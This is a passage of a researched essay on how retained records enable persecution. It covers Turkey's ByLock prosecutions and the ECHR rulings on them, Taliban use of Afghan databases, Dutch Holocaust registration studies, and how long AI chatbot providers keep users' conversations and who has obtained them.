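According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkey's national intelligence agency, MİT, gained access to the main server of the ByLock messaging app in Lithuania in early 2016. By May it was sharing the data with the police and other bodies, including the IP addresses of people who had connected. MİT gave the raw data to prosecutors only in December, when an Ankara court ordered its examination. The police had been arresting people based on the data since at least September, and MİT's disclosures led to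 thousands of investigations.

Yüksel Yalçınkaya taught at a state school in the city of Kayseri. The government dismissed him after the coup attempt, along with tens of thousands of other public employees. A police report on 147 dismissed Kayseri teachers named him as a ByLock user but did not explain how the police had identified him. A later report gave his user number and classed him as an "orange" user, without defining the term. He said he had never heard of the app.

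The other evidence was an anonymous phone call, an account at the movement's bank, and membership of a teachers' union and an educational association, both legal until the government closed them by decree in July 2016. The police said Yalçınkaya first connected to ByLock in October 2015, seven months before Türkiye's National Security Council first called the movement a terrorist organisation. The court in Kayseri convicted him in March 2017.

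Turkish courts up to the highest level also regarded ByLock use as sufficient for a conviction, even without other evidence, according to Statewatch, a British civil liberties group. JURIST's *ECHR rules Turkey breached rights convention in ByLock messaging app case* (2023) explains that anyone found to have downloaded the app could face terrorism charges regardless of the content of their messages.

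Officials repeatedly lowered the number of alleged ByLock users. They first reported about 215,000, which was the number of accounts on the server, and later about 102,000 people. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that more than 11,000 phone numbers were on the list by mistake, which left about 90,000. The owners of those phones had installed unrelated apps, such as a music player or a compass for finding the direction of Mecca, and hidden code in the apps had connected their phones to the ByLock server. Officials had wrongly identified roughly one in nine of the 102,000, counting only the errors they admitted.

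The Turkish government's case is stronger than it looks from those numbers. The government argued that Gülen's followers had secretly infiltrated the state, that some of them had just tried to overthrow it by force, and that they used ByLock because it was secret. The prosecutors in Yalçınkaya's case said that the app had been developed on Gülen's instructions for members only, and that a new user could get the installation file only from an existing member. The claim about installation was wrong for at least part of the app's life, since the app had been available in public app stores. But the European Court accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary commercial app and that using it could suggest some connection with the movement.

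In September 2023 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkish courts had convicted ByLock users of membership of an armed terrorist organisation almost automatically, without establishing that each person had the knowledge and intent the crime requires. This breached Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law and which a state may not suspend even in an emergency. The Court also found Yalçınkaya's trial unfair, because the defence never saw the raw data and the Turkish courts did not properly examine whether it was reliable. It found that convicting him partly for belonging to a lawful union violated his freedom of association.

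The Turkish justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, responded that the Court had exceeded its authority by reassessing evidence that Turkish courts at every level had accepted. The Court's Turkish judge, Saadet Yüksel, dissented. According to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group run by Turkish exiles, she has maintained in later cases that Türkiye's approach to ByLock violated neither the right to a fair trial nor the principle of legality.

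Thousands of people had been convicted in the same way, so the Court began to decide their cases in batches:

| Judgment | Date | People | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yalçınkaya | September 2023 | 1 | Punishment without law, unfair trial, breach of freedom of association |
| Demirhan and Others | July 2025 | 239 | Punishment without law, unfair trial |
| Three group judgments | December 2025 | About 2,440 | Punishment without law, unfair trial |
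| Yasak | May 2026 | 1 | Punishment without law, inhuman or degrading treatment |
| Three group judgments | September 2026 | 947 | Violations in the cases of people convicted over ByLock |

The European Court of Human Rights' summary of the Demirhan case, *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2025), states that the Court had already notified the government of 5,000 similar applications and that thousands more were still arriving. The December 2025 figure comes from MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ‘ByLock’ cases*, and the September 2026 figure from Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026).

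The Yasak case raised a harder question, which MLSA, a Turkish legal aid group, described before the ruling as whether a conviction breaches the Convention when there is evidence besides ByLock. A smaller panel of the Court found no violation in 2024. ECBA's *Grand Chamber Finds Violation of Article 7 in Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) reports that the Grand Chamber reversed that decision, finding by 11 votes to 6 that the conviction violated the ban on punishment without law.

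These rulings have helped the applicants less than one might expect. In follow-up cases, the Court has declined to award compensation and told applicants they can ask Turkish courts to reopen their cases, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. In September 2026, three years after the Yalçınkaya judgment, Istanbul member of parliament Mustafa Yeneroğlu was still calling for a law that would give people convicted over ByLock a way to get a retrial.

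### The databases left in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they also took over the overthrown government's computer systems. Foreign governments and international organisations had helped build several of these for ordinary administrative reasons. Fingerprints on a payroll, for example, made it harder for commanders to collect wages for soldiers who did not exist. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2022 that the identity and payroll systems under Taliban control held iris scans, fingerprints, photographs, occupations, home addresses and the names of relatives.

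Human Rights Watch concluded that the Taliban might already have used this information in some cases. Part of the evidence came from a former military commander, who said that the Taliban had taken his fingerprints and scanned his irises while they held him. That suggests they had working equipment, but it doesn't prove that they matched him to an old record. Press reports from 2016 and 2017, well before the takeover, also described Taliban fighters stopping buses and using biometric scanners to pick out members of the security forces, whom they then killed.

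The evidence about ordinary personnel files is stronger. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first two and a half months of Taliban rule. It reported that the Taliban had used employment records the old government left behind to find people to arrest and execute. The Taliban also created new records by telling surrendering soldiers to register for a letter guaranteeing their safety, and then detained and killed some of those who registered.

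It is well established that the Taliban gained control of the databases and used some government records to find victims, but not that the biometric systems led to many killings.

### How these cases differ from the paper ones

In the paper cases, such as Salamanca, much of the effort went into collecting the records, but MİT obtained a whole messaging network's data from a server in another country. Copying digital records also leaves the originals in place, so the holder may not notice or, like Matolka, may not know how much was taken. Whoever has the copy can keep it until it becomes useful. MİT was already circulating the ByLock data two months before the coup attempt that led to the mass arrests.

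The records also proved less about people than a party's dues book would. The ByLock data often showed only that a phone had contacted a server, and in Belarus pressing a start button could be enough for an arrest. Officials can check for contact automatically, without reading anything, so they may be tempted to use it in place of evidence of what a person thought or did.

Few people used ByLock or wrote to Belaruski Hajun, so doing either revealed something about a person's sympathies. Popular AI chatbots have so many users that a persecutor would learn almost nothing from the fact that someone has an account, unless the government has banned the service. The persecutor would have to search the chats, which is more work but reveals far more about each person.

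Mistakes in digital records can also affect many people at once. A Dutch clerk who misread a form in 1941 put the wrong tab on one card, but the Turkish authorities put more than 11,000 phone numbers on the list of suspects by wrongly assuming that every phone connecting to the ByLock server belonged to a ByLock user. Correcting the mistake took more than a year from the first arrests. A mass search of chat logs could produce errors on a similar or larger scale.

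Kiryl's case is probably the closest to that of someone using an AI chatbot. He followed the usual advice and deleted everything he could, but somebody else had the copy used to convict him, and he would have been protected only if they had deleted it too. A chatbot user has the same problem with the provider's copy.

None of these cases involved an AI company's logs. There appears to be no publicly documented case since then of a government using such logs to persecute people, although police already request them in ordinary criminal investigations. The first such case might not become public quickly. The ByLock operation became public because prosecutors needed the data in court, but a government that used chat logs only to decide whom to watch or whom to stop at the border would have no reason to reveal that it was doing so.

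## Did the records make the difference, or would the persecution have happened anyway?

Researchers have looked most closely at the Netherlands to judge how many victims persecutors would have found without lists. The country had an unusually thorough population register and the highest Jewish death rate in occupied western Europe.

### The case that the register cost lives

About 73 per cent of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. At the Belgian rate, about 46,000 more of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands would have survived. The three countries are reasonable to compare. All were parliamentary democracies when Germany invaded in 1940, and in all three the Germans left most daily administration to local officials, according to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, an overview by the historians Pim Griffioen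 and Ron Zeller.

Lernen aus der Geschichte describes registration in Belgium as far less systematic than in the Netherlands. The Dutch historian Hans Blom stressed the Dutch register and hard-to-forge identity cards. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, reads Blom as giving this efficient bureaucracy the most weight.

Seltzer and Anderson also compare two groups within the Netherlands, where Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. They think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. This would be strong evidence that the records made a difference if it were right, since both groups faced the same occupiers and the same police.

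But later work has undermined it. Tammes (2017), in *Surviving the Holocaust*, checked 76,916 Jews on an Amsterdam registration list from May 1941 against lists of the dead. After adjustment for age, social class, mixed marriage and other characteristics, people born abroad had 59 per cent higher odds of survival than those born in the Netherlands. Everyone in the study was on the list, so avoiding registration can't explain the difference.

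The refugees may have had a better idea of what the Nazis intended. Some German Jews also held posts in the Jewish Council, which passed on the Germans' orders, or at the Westerbork transit camp, where they could delay the deportation of relatives and compatriots. Nationwide, Croes found no difference in survival between Jews of German and Dutch nationality.

### What else differed between the three countries

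The Netherlands had a civilian occupation government dominated by the SS and the Nazi Party, and four of its five leading officials were Austrian Nazis. Belgium and occupied France had military governments, which were less eager to assign men to the persecution. Blom adds that the Netherlands was crowded, had few forests to hide in, and bordered Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea.

Belgian registration was also better than its reputation. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how Belgian municipalities built a separate register of Jews. Antwerp hired forty temporary workers, and clerks there copied changes from the population register every day. In Paris, a police department kept the Jewish register up to date. French provincial records had more gaps and typing errors, but Tammes doubts that these explain much of the difference in survival.

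Events in France in 1942 show how much the persecution depended on the police. In mid-July, French police used names and addresses from French files to arrest almost 13,000 Jews in the Paris region. After church leaders protested and the United States put pressure on the collaborationist Vichy government, it suspended large-scale arrests by its police in early September, even though the files still existed. The Germans had thirty trains ready for October and used none of them.

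An address list also loses its value when people leave home. In both Belgium and the Netherlands, about half of the Jews who received written call-up orders ignored them. The German military police in Belgium turned to open street raids, which drove most of the remaining Jews into hiding, and deportations dropped permanently by the end of October 1942. In the Netherlands, the Germans combined threats with temporary exemptions, which covered 46,000 people at their peak. Many of them stayed at their registered addresses until the Germans withdrew the exemptions and sent police to collect them. Organised hiding networks also appeared there about eight months later than in Belgium.

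Griffioen and Zeller attribute almost a third of the gap between the Netherlands and Belgium to the regular police. Dutch police arrested almost 19 per cent of the country's Jews, while Belgian police had a part in the arrest of 7 per cent of Belgium's. But this estimate doesn't separate the effect of the police from that of the register. Tammes notes that Amsterdam policemen already had people's addresses when they collected thousands of them from their homes in the evenings.

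### Survival from town to town

Croes and Tammes compared municipalities within the Netherlands, which avoided the problem of comparing countries. The municipalities compiled lists of their Jewish residents in 1941 and 1942, mostly for the German security police, and many kept copies. The two researchers recovered lists covering 126,619 people in 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish inhabitants. They then looked for each person in *In Memoriam*, a book of the Dutch Jewish dead.

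Their computer matched people by date of birth and the first two letters of their first name and surname, and counted anyone without a match as a survivor. A single misspelling could therefore cause a victim to be miscounted. This is probably why their survival rate, 29.6 per cent, is slightly above the accepted 27.1 per cent.

Survival rates varied widely by place. In the province of Utrecht 51 per cent survived, compared with 20 per cent in Drenthe. The rate was 59 per cent in Aalten, near the German border, and 19 per cent in neighbouring Winterswijk. The Conversation's *Anne Frank and the Holocaust* uses later figures and gives death rates from about 38 per cent in Eindhoven to 89 per cent in Assen.

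All of these places had carried out the same registration. Tammes went through the mayors' correspondence with the national inspectorate and found no municipality that had sabotaged the registration. Croes concludes that registration did not doom the people on the lists and could at most make the persecutors' work easier.

Tammes goes further and treats the local variation as strong evidence that registration didn't help the persecutors at all. That doesn't follow, because a register that every town shared could have raised the death rate in all of them, even though it can't explain why the rates differed.

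Croes thinks the hunt for people in hiding deserves more attention. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands hid and that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium, where a similar number hid, at most 8,240 were caught. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis who worked for bounties caught about 8,370 Jews, though it is unclear how many were in hiding. Relative to population, the security police's Amsterdam office caught ten times as many people as its Maastricht office. An old address is little help in finding someone who has left it, so informers and bounties probably mattered more than records at this stage.

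Statistical support for this explanation is mixed. Survival was lower in the district of the most violent security police office than in the districts of moderately violent ones, but not significantly lower than in those of the least violent. *Associating Locality-Level Characteristics With Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2019) is a larger analysis, covering about 118,000 people in 102 municipalities. It found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of collaborating policemen raised the odds of deportation by only 7 per cent. The same increase in the share of Catholics lowered the odds by 19 per cent, perhaps because the Catholic church had protested against the deportations.

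### Killing without lists

Tammes also compared 21 countries and territories that the Nazis occupied or that collaborated with them, by whether the authorities registered Jews before deporting or killing them. The death rate tended to be higher where they did not, although the trend was weak enough to be due to chance. High death rates without registration suggest that it was not essential. The table shows some of these cases beside the three western countries.

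| Place | Registration before deportation or killing | Share of Jews killed |
|---|---|---|
| Kavala (Greece, under Bulgarian occupation) | Yes | 92% |
| Netherlands | Yes | 73% |
| Belgium | Yes | 40% |
| France | Yes | 25% |
| Bulgaria | Yes | 18% |
| Latvia | Partly, or too late | 95% |
| Romania | Partly, or too late | 50% |
| Denmark | No | Under 10% |

In much of eastern Europe, German killing squads shot people in or near the towns where they lived. The Germans took Riga on 1 July 1941 and murdered thousands of Jews there over the following months, though the authorities did not register the city's Jews until September. Local nationalists and policemen had probably pointed out the victims. In Vilnius the Germans demanded a list of the city's Jews in August, never got it, and forced them into a ghetto the next month anyway.

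These cases show that a persecutor can do without lists when victims live close together and local people are willing to identify them. They are weaker evidence about the Netherlands, where the occupiers wanted to avoid public violence and had to pick out victims from a largely integrated population. The comparison covers only 21 cases, and the methods of killing differed greatly between east and west, so it cannot rule out that registration helped in some cases.

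Denmark might seem to show that people survive when the persecutor has no list. In the summer of 1943 the Germans stopped leaving the Danish government in place and began preparing deportations. On 31 August three men stole papers from the law office of the Jewish community's chairman. The community moved its files to public archives on 8 September, and when German soldiers raided its offices on 17 September they found little of use. Then the date of the planned round-up leaked, Rabbi Marcus Melchior warned his congregation, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people to Sweden by boat.

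Tammes gives weight to the missing lists, but *A Dutch Historian Explains Why Jews Fared Worse in the Netherlands than Denmark* (Blom, 2005) attributes the escape of Denmark's Jews to other factors. The country's Jewish population was small, Sweden was close and had recently become willing to take refugees, and the German navy made little effort to stop the boats. By late 1943 more people in western Europe were also ready to resist. Given these conditions, most Jews there might have escaped even if the Germans had held a complete list.

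Something similar happened in Rome that October. The SS officer Theodor Dannecker had a stolen membership list of the Jewish community, a second list from the Italian Interior Ministry and a map of the city. But rumours of the operation had circulated for days, and many people had already fled or hidden.

In Rwanda in 1994, killers identified Tutsi through both written records and personal knowledge. Militiamen at roadblocks demanded identity cards, which stated the holder's ethnicity, and killed people whose cards listed them as Tutsi. In the countryside, neighbours often knew which families were Tutsi and needed no card. The cards probably mattered most where killers and victims were strangers.

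Neighbours also influenced the persecution in the Netherlands. *Neighbors in the Netherlands* (von Frijtag Drabbe Kunzel, 2025) recounts how local Nazis began the agitation in Hilversum, a town with 2,461 Jewish residents, and the mayor issued the first restrictions on movement. Other residents' disapproval slowed the isolation of the town's Jews.

### Two attacks on the records

The Dutch resistance tried to destroy the registers during the occupation, and these attempts offer a rough test of how much the persecutors depended on the records. On 27 March 1943, nine members of a group that forged identity cards entered the Amsterdam population registry dressed as policemen. They overpowered the guards, emptied the filing cabinets onto the floor, poured fuel over the papers and set off explosives. Officials had been able to detect the group's forgeries by checking cards against the register.

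The fire destroyed only 15 per cent of the data, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. But nobody could use the archive for a long time, and sympathetic clerks used the mess to insert false entries. An informer betrayed the group, and the Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers that July.

The attack did not stop the deportations. Between early March and late July 1943 the Germans deported more than 34,000 Jews from the Netherlands to the Sobibor extermination camp. The office that organised the deportations had held its own copies of the registration data since October 1941, and municipalities had sent it new lists of addresses in 1942. Burning the registry in 1943 could help people with forged papers, but it left the office's copies intact.

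The second attack was on the Kleykamp building in The Hague, which held a receipt for every identity card, with a photograph and signature, so the police could quickly verify any card. Six British Mosquito bombers destroyed the building at the request of the Dutch resistance. They killed 59 employees, including some who had been secretly altering documents to help people in hiding. The raid also burned most of the original forms on which Jews had registered.

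The raid must have taken place in 1944, although the Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers* dates it to Tuesday 11 April 1943. Tammes dates it to April 1944, Anne Frank mentioned it in her diary on 15 April 1944, and 11 April was a Tuesday in 1944 but not in 1943.

The raid made it much easier to forge identity cards and look after people in hiding, but by then the Germans had carried out most of the deportations. The last round-ups in Amsterdam had taken place more than six months earlier. Neither attack shows what would have happened if the Dutch had destroyed the files in May 1940, before anyone copied them.

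### Could the persecutor simply make new records?

Destroying old records may achieve little if a government can order people to register again. The German occupiers ordered a new registration in 1941, even though they already controlled the population register.

The German occupiers of the Netherlands first planned to compile a list of Jews from existing registers, without asking the people concerned. But Lentz, the head of population registration, told them that tracing everyone's grandparents through older records would take years, so they ordered people to report their ancestry themselves.

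The old records still helped make the new ones complete. Few people evaded the order, partly because many assumed the authorities could easily find the same facts in government files or congregation records. Municipal clerks compared each form with the person's existing card. In March 1942 Lentz asked mayors to look for people who had not registered, by checking the cards for congregation membership, Jewish-sounding names and relatives of known Jews. Lying would have been much easier if the government had had no such files.

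New registration also takes time, and people sometimes refuse to cooperate. When Italian forces left Athens in 1943, they destroyed their lists of the city's Jews. The Germans demanded a new list, but Rabbi Elia Barzilai and the Jewish community's leaders refused to provide one. The Germans then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue and report there regularly, and deported Jews from the city in March 1944, about six months after the Italian surrender. In Amsterdam, the municipality took until May 1941, four months after the order, to send in its registration forms.

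A delay gives people a chance to escape only if they recognise the danger and have somewhere to go. Dutch Jews had about eighteen months between the registration order and the first transports to the death camps, but in 1941 they could hardly have known what was coming. The time registration takes therefore offers limited protection, and even less against persecutors who hide their intentions.

The objection is less persuasive for chat logs than for ancestry. A government can ask about a person's grandparents again and check the answer against other relatives' papers. But if no copy survives of what someone asked a chatbot ten years ago, the government can't recover it by making people fill in a form. It could ask friends or search the person's devices, but it would usually learn much less.

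### Speed, reach and precision

Records are neither necessary nor sufficient for persecution. Killers murdered almost all of Latvia's Jews without a complete register, while most Jews in France survived despite registration. Where records did make a difference, they sped up persecution, extended it to more people or helped persecutors choose their targets more accurately.

The Paris arrests of July 1942 are the clearest example of records making persecution faster. Police had thousands of current addresses and could make arrests before most people had gone into hiding. In Belgium, once people had left their addresses, the Germans mostly had to track them down individually.

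The Dutch registration also included people whom other lists would have missed. About 8 per cent of the Jews on the Amsterdam list no longer belonged to a Jewish congregation, so congregations' membership rolls might not have included them. The occupiers had them on file because they had Jewish grandparents. They still survived more often than other Jews, probably because they had more non-Jewish friends and relatives who could help them.

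Better records could prevent mistakes, but they did not always spare people. In the part of France that Italy had occupied, SS men had no name lists, so they stopped men in the street and deported those who were circumcised. In the Netherlands, registration let the occupiers be more exact. Their first count showed 18,886 Jews married to non-Jews, a group they had exempted from deportation. Officials distrusted the number and ordered a second registration in September 1942. By late November, only about 9,500 people had made the required declaration. Tammes thinks that without these counts, thousands more might have qualified for exemption.

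The Dutch register probably increased the death toll, especially in the first months of the deportations, when many people still lived at their registered addresses. Nobody has shown how much of the gap of 46,000 deaths it explains, and the occupation government, the police and the lack of early hiding places also contributed. Records probably matter more when the persecutor is looking for something that neighbours can't see. Many people in a Dutch town knew which families were Jewish, but few know what their neighbours have typed into a chatbot.

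## What do AI companies keep, for how long, and who has already obtained it?

A chatbot's provider keeps at least one copy of what a person types, and often keeps several for different purposes and lengths of time. Deleting a chat removes some of these copies within weeks but does not affect others.

### The path of a message

Suppose a woman whose visa has expired asks a chatbot whether her landlord can report her. The company receives her message along with information about her account, device and internet connection. Google says in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) that it always collects a location from users of its Gemini chatbot, by default from their IP address or from the home and work addresses in their Google account. Google says it blurs the location to an area of more than three square kilometres before storing it with the chat, though its list of saved activity also includes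 IP addresses. The blurring does little to hide who she is, because she is signed in to an account that probably has her name on it.

The copy she can see is in her account history, where the provider saves her question and the answer so that she can come back to them.

Software also checks whether the conversation breaks the provider's rules. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. For the last five of those years, Anthropic could have a record that she had apparently broken its rules, but not the text needed to check whether the software was right. A question about a landlord shouldn't be flagged, but one about forged papers might be. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, complain that users can't see the criteria.

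In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis found that the providers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all reserve the right to have staff or contractors read conversations. Only Gemini warned users of this in the chat window. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, then keeps the reviewed copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. If the woman mentioned her street and her employer, removing her account name from the chat would not hide her identity.

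All five also train their models on consumer chats by default. Deleting a message doesn't remove it from a model that has already trained on it, as Anthropic acknowledges. A persecutor seems unlikely to prefer the model to the stored text as a source. Mireshghallah and Li think researchers have concentrated on too few of the dangers. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, and 92 per cent dealt with models memorising their training data or with cryptographic protection against direct leaks of chats.

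A user who clicks the thumbs-up button may send the provider another copy of the conversation. Christakis found that at least two providers treat a single click as permission to use the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic keeps feedback for five years. Google keeps it for up to three years, and if the user has turned off activity history, Google attaches the last 24 hours of their chats to the feedback.

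The provider may also store *derived data*, which it computes from chats and keeps separately, such as memories, profiles, safety labels and trained models. Google says it collects chat summaries and "personalized insights" that Gemini generates. A summary might reduce a year of worried questions to one line about an expired visa, which is much easier to search for than the questions. Google tells users to delete a past chat if they want Gemini to stop drawing on it, but Google keeps their saved instructions until they delete those too.

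When the woman deletes the conversation, it disappears from her account at once. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already been separated from her account or must be kept for security or legal reasons. If she had uploaded a scan of her visa and ChatGPT had saved it as a separate file, she would have to delete that too. Mireshghallah and Li reported in 2025 that Google could take two months to complete a deletion and keep encrypted backups for up to six months.

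Companies are therefore most likely to keep a deleted chat if software flagged it, a reviewer read it, the user sent it as feedback, or they used it to train a model. A court order can also require them to keep all other deleted chats.

Temporary chats are still stored, but for less time. OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps them for 72 hours.

### Retention periods

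Five of the six large providers publish their terms in enough detail to compare directly. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, explains its retention periods in its privacy policy (2026). xAI, the maker of Grok, now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence, and its current consumer terms are in SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). Meta is vaguer, and says in a privacy policy passage quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company policies, that it decides case by case how long to keep data. The table covers ordinary consumer accounts.

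| Provider | If the user leaves the chat alone | If the user deletes it | Copies that may last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Chats separated from the account, chats kept for security or legal reasons, files saved separately |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes it | Up to 30 days | Training data and feedback (5 years), flagged text (2 years), safety scores (7 years) |
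| Google | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | About 2 months in 2025 | Human-reviewed chats and feedback (3 years) |
| Meta | "as long as we need it" | Case by case | Whatever its legal and operational needs require |
| SpaceXSI | No fixed period in its terms | Up to 30 days | Whatever the law requires |
| DeepSeek | As long as the account exists | No fixed period | Data on users who break its rules, for as long as it needs to deal with the violation |

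Most people never delete their chats, so how long companies keep undeleted chats probably matters more to them than the advertised 30 days after deletion. Of the six companies, only Google has a policy that sets a default time limit for keeping untouched chats. A ChatGPT user who signed up in 2023 and never cleared their history still has all of it on OpenAI's servers.

How long Anthropic keeps consumer chats depends on whether users let it train on them. Until September 2025, it did not train on these chats unless users had reported them to the company. It then gave users until 28 September to opt out of training. Mireshghallah and Li report that if users did not opt out, Anthropic would train on their chats and keep them for five years instead of 30 days.

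The two periods start at different points. The 30 days run from when a user deletes a chat. The five years apply to a de-identified copy in Anthropic's training systems, and only for chats the user started or resumed after turning the setting on. Christakis interprets the policy to mean that a user can override the five years by deleting the chat. But Anthropic commits only to removing a deleted chat from its storage systems and not training future models on it. It doesn't say what happens to a de-identified copy already in the training data. Christakis recommends that retention not depend on the user's training choice.

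Business customers usually get better terms than consumers. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company automatically deletes within 30 days what businesses send through its programming interface, but business users of its chat product keep their history until they delete it, as consumers do. At OpenAI, the employer's retention policy can determine when a chat is deleted. Google has separate terms for work and school accounts, and DeepSeek leaves the matter to the developers who build products on its models.

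The strictest arrangement is *zero data retention*, in which the provider agrees to keep no prompts or answers once it has replied. In its business terms of May 2026, since replaced, xAI promised to delete content covered by this arrangement within an hour, and ordinary business content within 30 days of the session. It added that it could not produce deleted content even under a subpoena.

Zero retention lasts only as long as the contract that promises it. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30 days of storage for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping one will work. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. Less than three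 months later, Anthropic restored zero retention for eligible businesses until a new system is ready that will store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

Anthropic withdrew the June rule after talking to more than 100 business customers. Consumers have nobody to negotiate for them, and neither the rule nor its withdrawal affected them, because Anthropic was storing their chats all along.

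All these periods are reported by the companies themselves, and outsiders can't easily check whether a company has erased a file. A Stanford team examined the privacy policies of six American developers and criticised long retention periods and a general lack of transparency (Stanford, 2025).

### What people tell chatbots

Long retention matters much more when chats contain intimate information. The research Christakis cites consistently finds that people tell chatbots intimate things at least as readily as they tell other people, because they feel anonymous and don't expect to be judged. *Trust No Bot* (2024), one of the works he cites, looked for personal disclosures in real conversations. In another, 76 per cent of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks.

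*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, Washington Post, 2026) identifies 12 court cases from the previous two years that cited chat logs. In one, a teenager was suing social media companies over his mental health. He had asked ChatGPT what his father meant by a remark about money and happiness, and the companies' lawyers put this and other intimate conversations into the public record.

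A student in Missouri asked ChatGPT how much trouble he was in after damaging cars in a campus car park, and later asked whether anyone could know it was him. A tyre salesman in Michigan, whose former employer was suing him, asked whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted. The judge in that lawsuit treated the salesman's conduct as "compelling evidence" that he was holding back information, and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

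None of this is persecution, but it shows that people tell chatbots about fears and intentions they would rarely put in a letter or on a form. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that with a chat log there is "no guessing at what your thought process is".

Meta's rules on personalisation also suggest what the logs contain. According to techyes' *Meta ai chats personalized advertising*, the company says it won't use AI chats about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership to personalise content. Twentieth-century regimes persecuted people on most of these grounds. Meta has to detect such chats to exclude them, and its promise to limit how it uses them doesn't stop it from storing them. DeepSeek tells users not to enter any sensitive information, including their religious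 beliefs, sexuality or immigration status, but a user with an immigration problem will probably mention it anyway.

Court cases and surveys don't establish what share of stored conversations reveal someone's religion, politics or immigration status. A dozen court cases are a tiny and unrepresentative sample, and people who answer surveys may misjudge their own behaviour. But even if only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had mentioned living in a country without permission, OpenAI would have a record of it for more than a million people.

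### What agents add

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering email or booking a flight, need access to the user's accounts. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, warns that tools connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may reach private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. Abdalla (2026) reports in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that O'Shaughnessy also said a government can obtain only what the company has collected and kept, and can use it against a particular person only if the company stored it in a way that links it to them.

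Google's agent, Gemini Spark, can work through a browser on Google's computers that holds the contents of pages and the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites. Spark also saves files on a remote computer, which can include sensitive information from the user's connected apps. Turning off or deleting the Gemini activity history doesn't affect this data, which the user has to clear in a different menu.

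According to OpenAI, data that ChatGPT has drawn from a connected app stays in the conversation until the user deletes the chat. Disconnecting the app only stops future access. OpenAI could keep chats and screenshots from Operator, an early agent that worked through a browser, for up to 90 days after the user deleted them, according to AIChief's *OpenAI's Operator Retains Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*. That was three times as long as for an ordinary chat.

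Agents also add other people's information to the log. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a protest group's messages from the past week may give the provider the names and words of everyone in the group. The other members never agreed to this and may never have used a chatbot. They can't delete the copy because it is in someone else's account.

### The New York Times case

The largest known transfer of chat logs from a provider resulted from The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2025, a federal court issued a preservation order requiring OpenAI to keep chats even after users deleted them.

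VentureBeat reported that OpenAI later confirmed it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats since the middle of that month. Users who deleted chats in the meantime were relying on a promise that OpenAI could no longer keep. One complained on X that his deleted chats were "being saved to be investigated by a judge", and more than a million people saw the post. Mireshghallah and Li note that the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

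OpenAI's current help page gives the usual 30 days and mentions no general order, so OpenAI apparently no longer has to preserve all new chats. In the same case, the court ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the other side's lawyers. Within three months, the demand had grown to 108 million de-identified conversations. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* leaves it unclear whether that figure includes the first 20 million, so the total is between 108 and 128 million. In June 2026, Christakis still described the 108 million as a demand that the court had not granted.

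Almost all the people in these conversations had nothing to do with the case. De-identification gives them some protection, since the lawyers don't receive a list of account names, but it can't reliably remove everything people write about themselves. The lawyers also have no interest in who the users are. They want to know what ChatGPT does with newspaper articles. The danger comes from the extra copy, which OpenAI doesn't control and can't delete on its own.

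The case also shows that a court can override a retention policy even when nobody involved wants to harm ChatGPT's users. The court was following ordinary rules of evidence in a country with independent judges. A government looking for dissidents could make the same two requests, asking the provider first to stop deleting chats and then to hand over what it has.

Smaller disclosures are more routine. In a divorce or an employment dispute, one side can demand the other's chats. OpenAI also gives some user data to governments on request and reports some users to the police on its own initiative.

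### Leaks and public links

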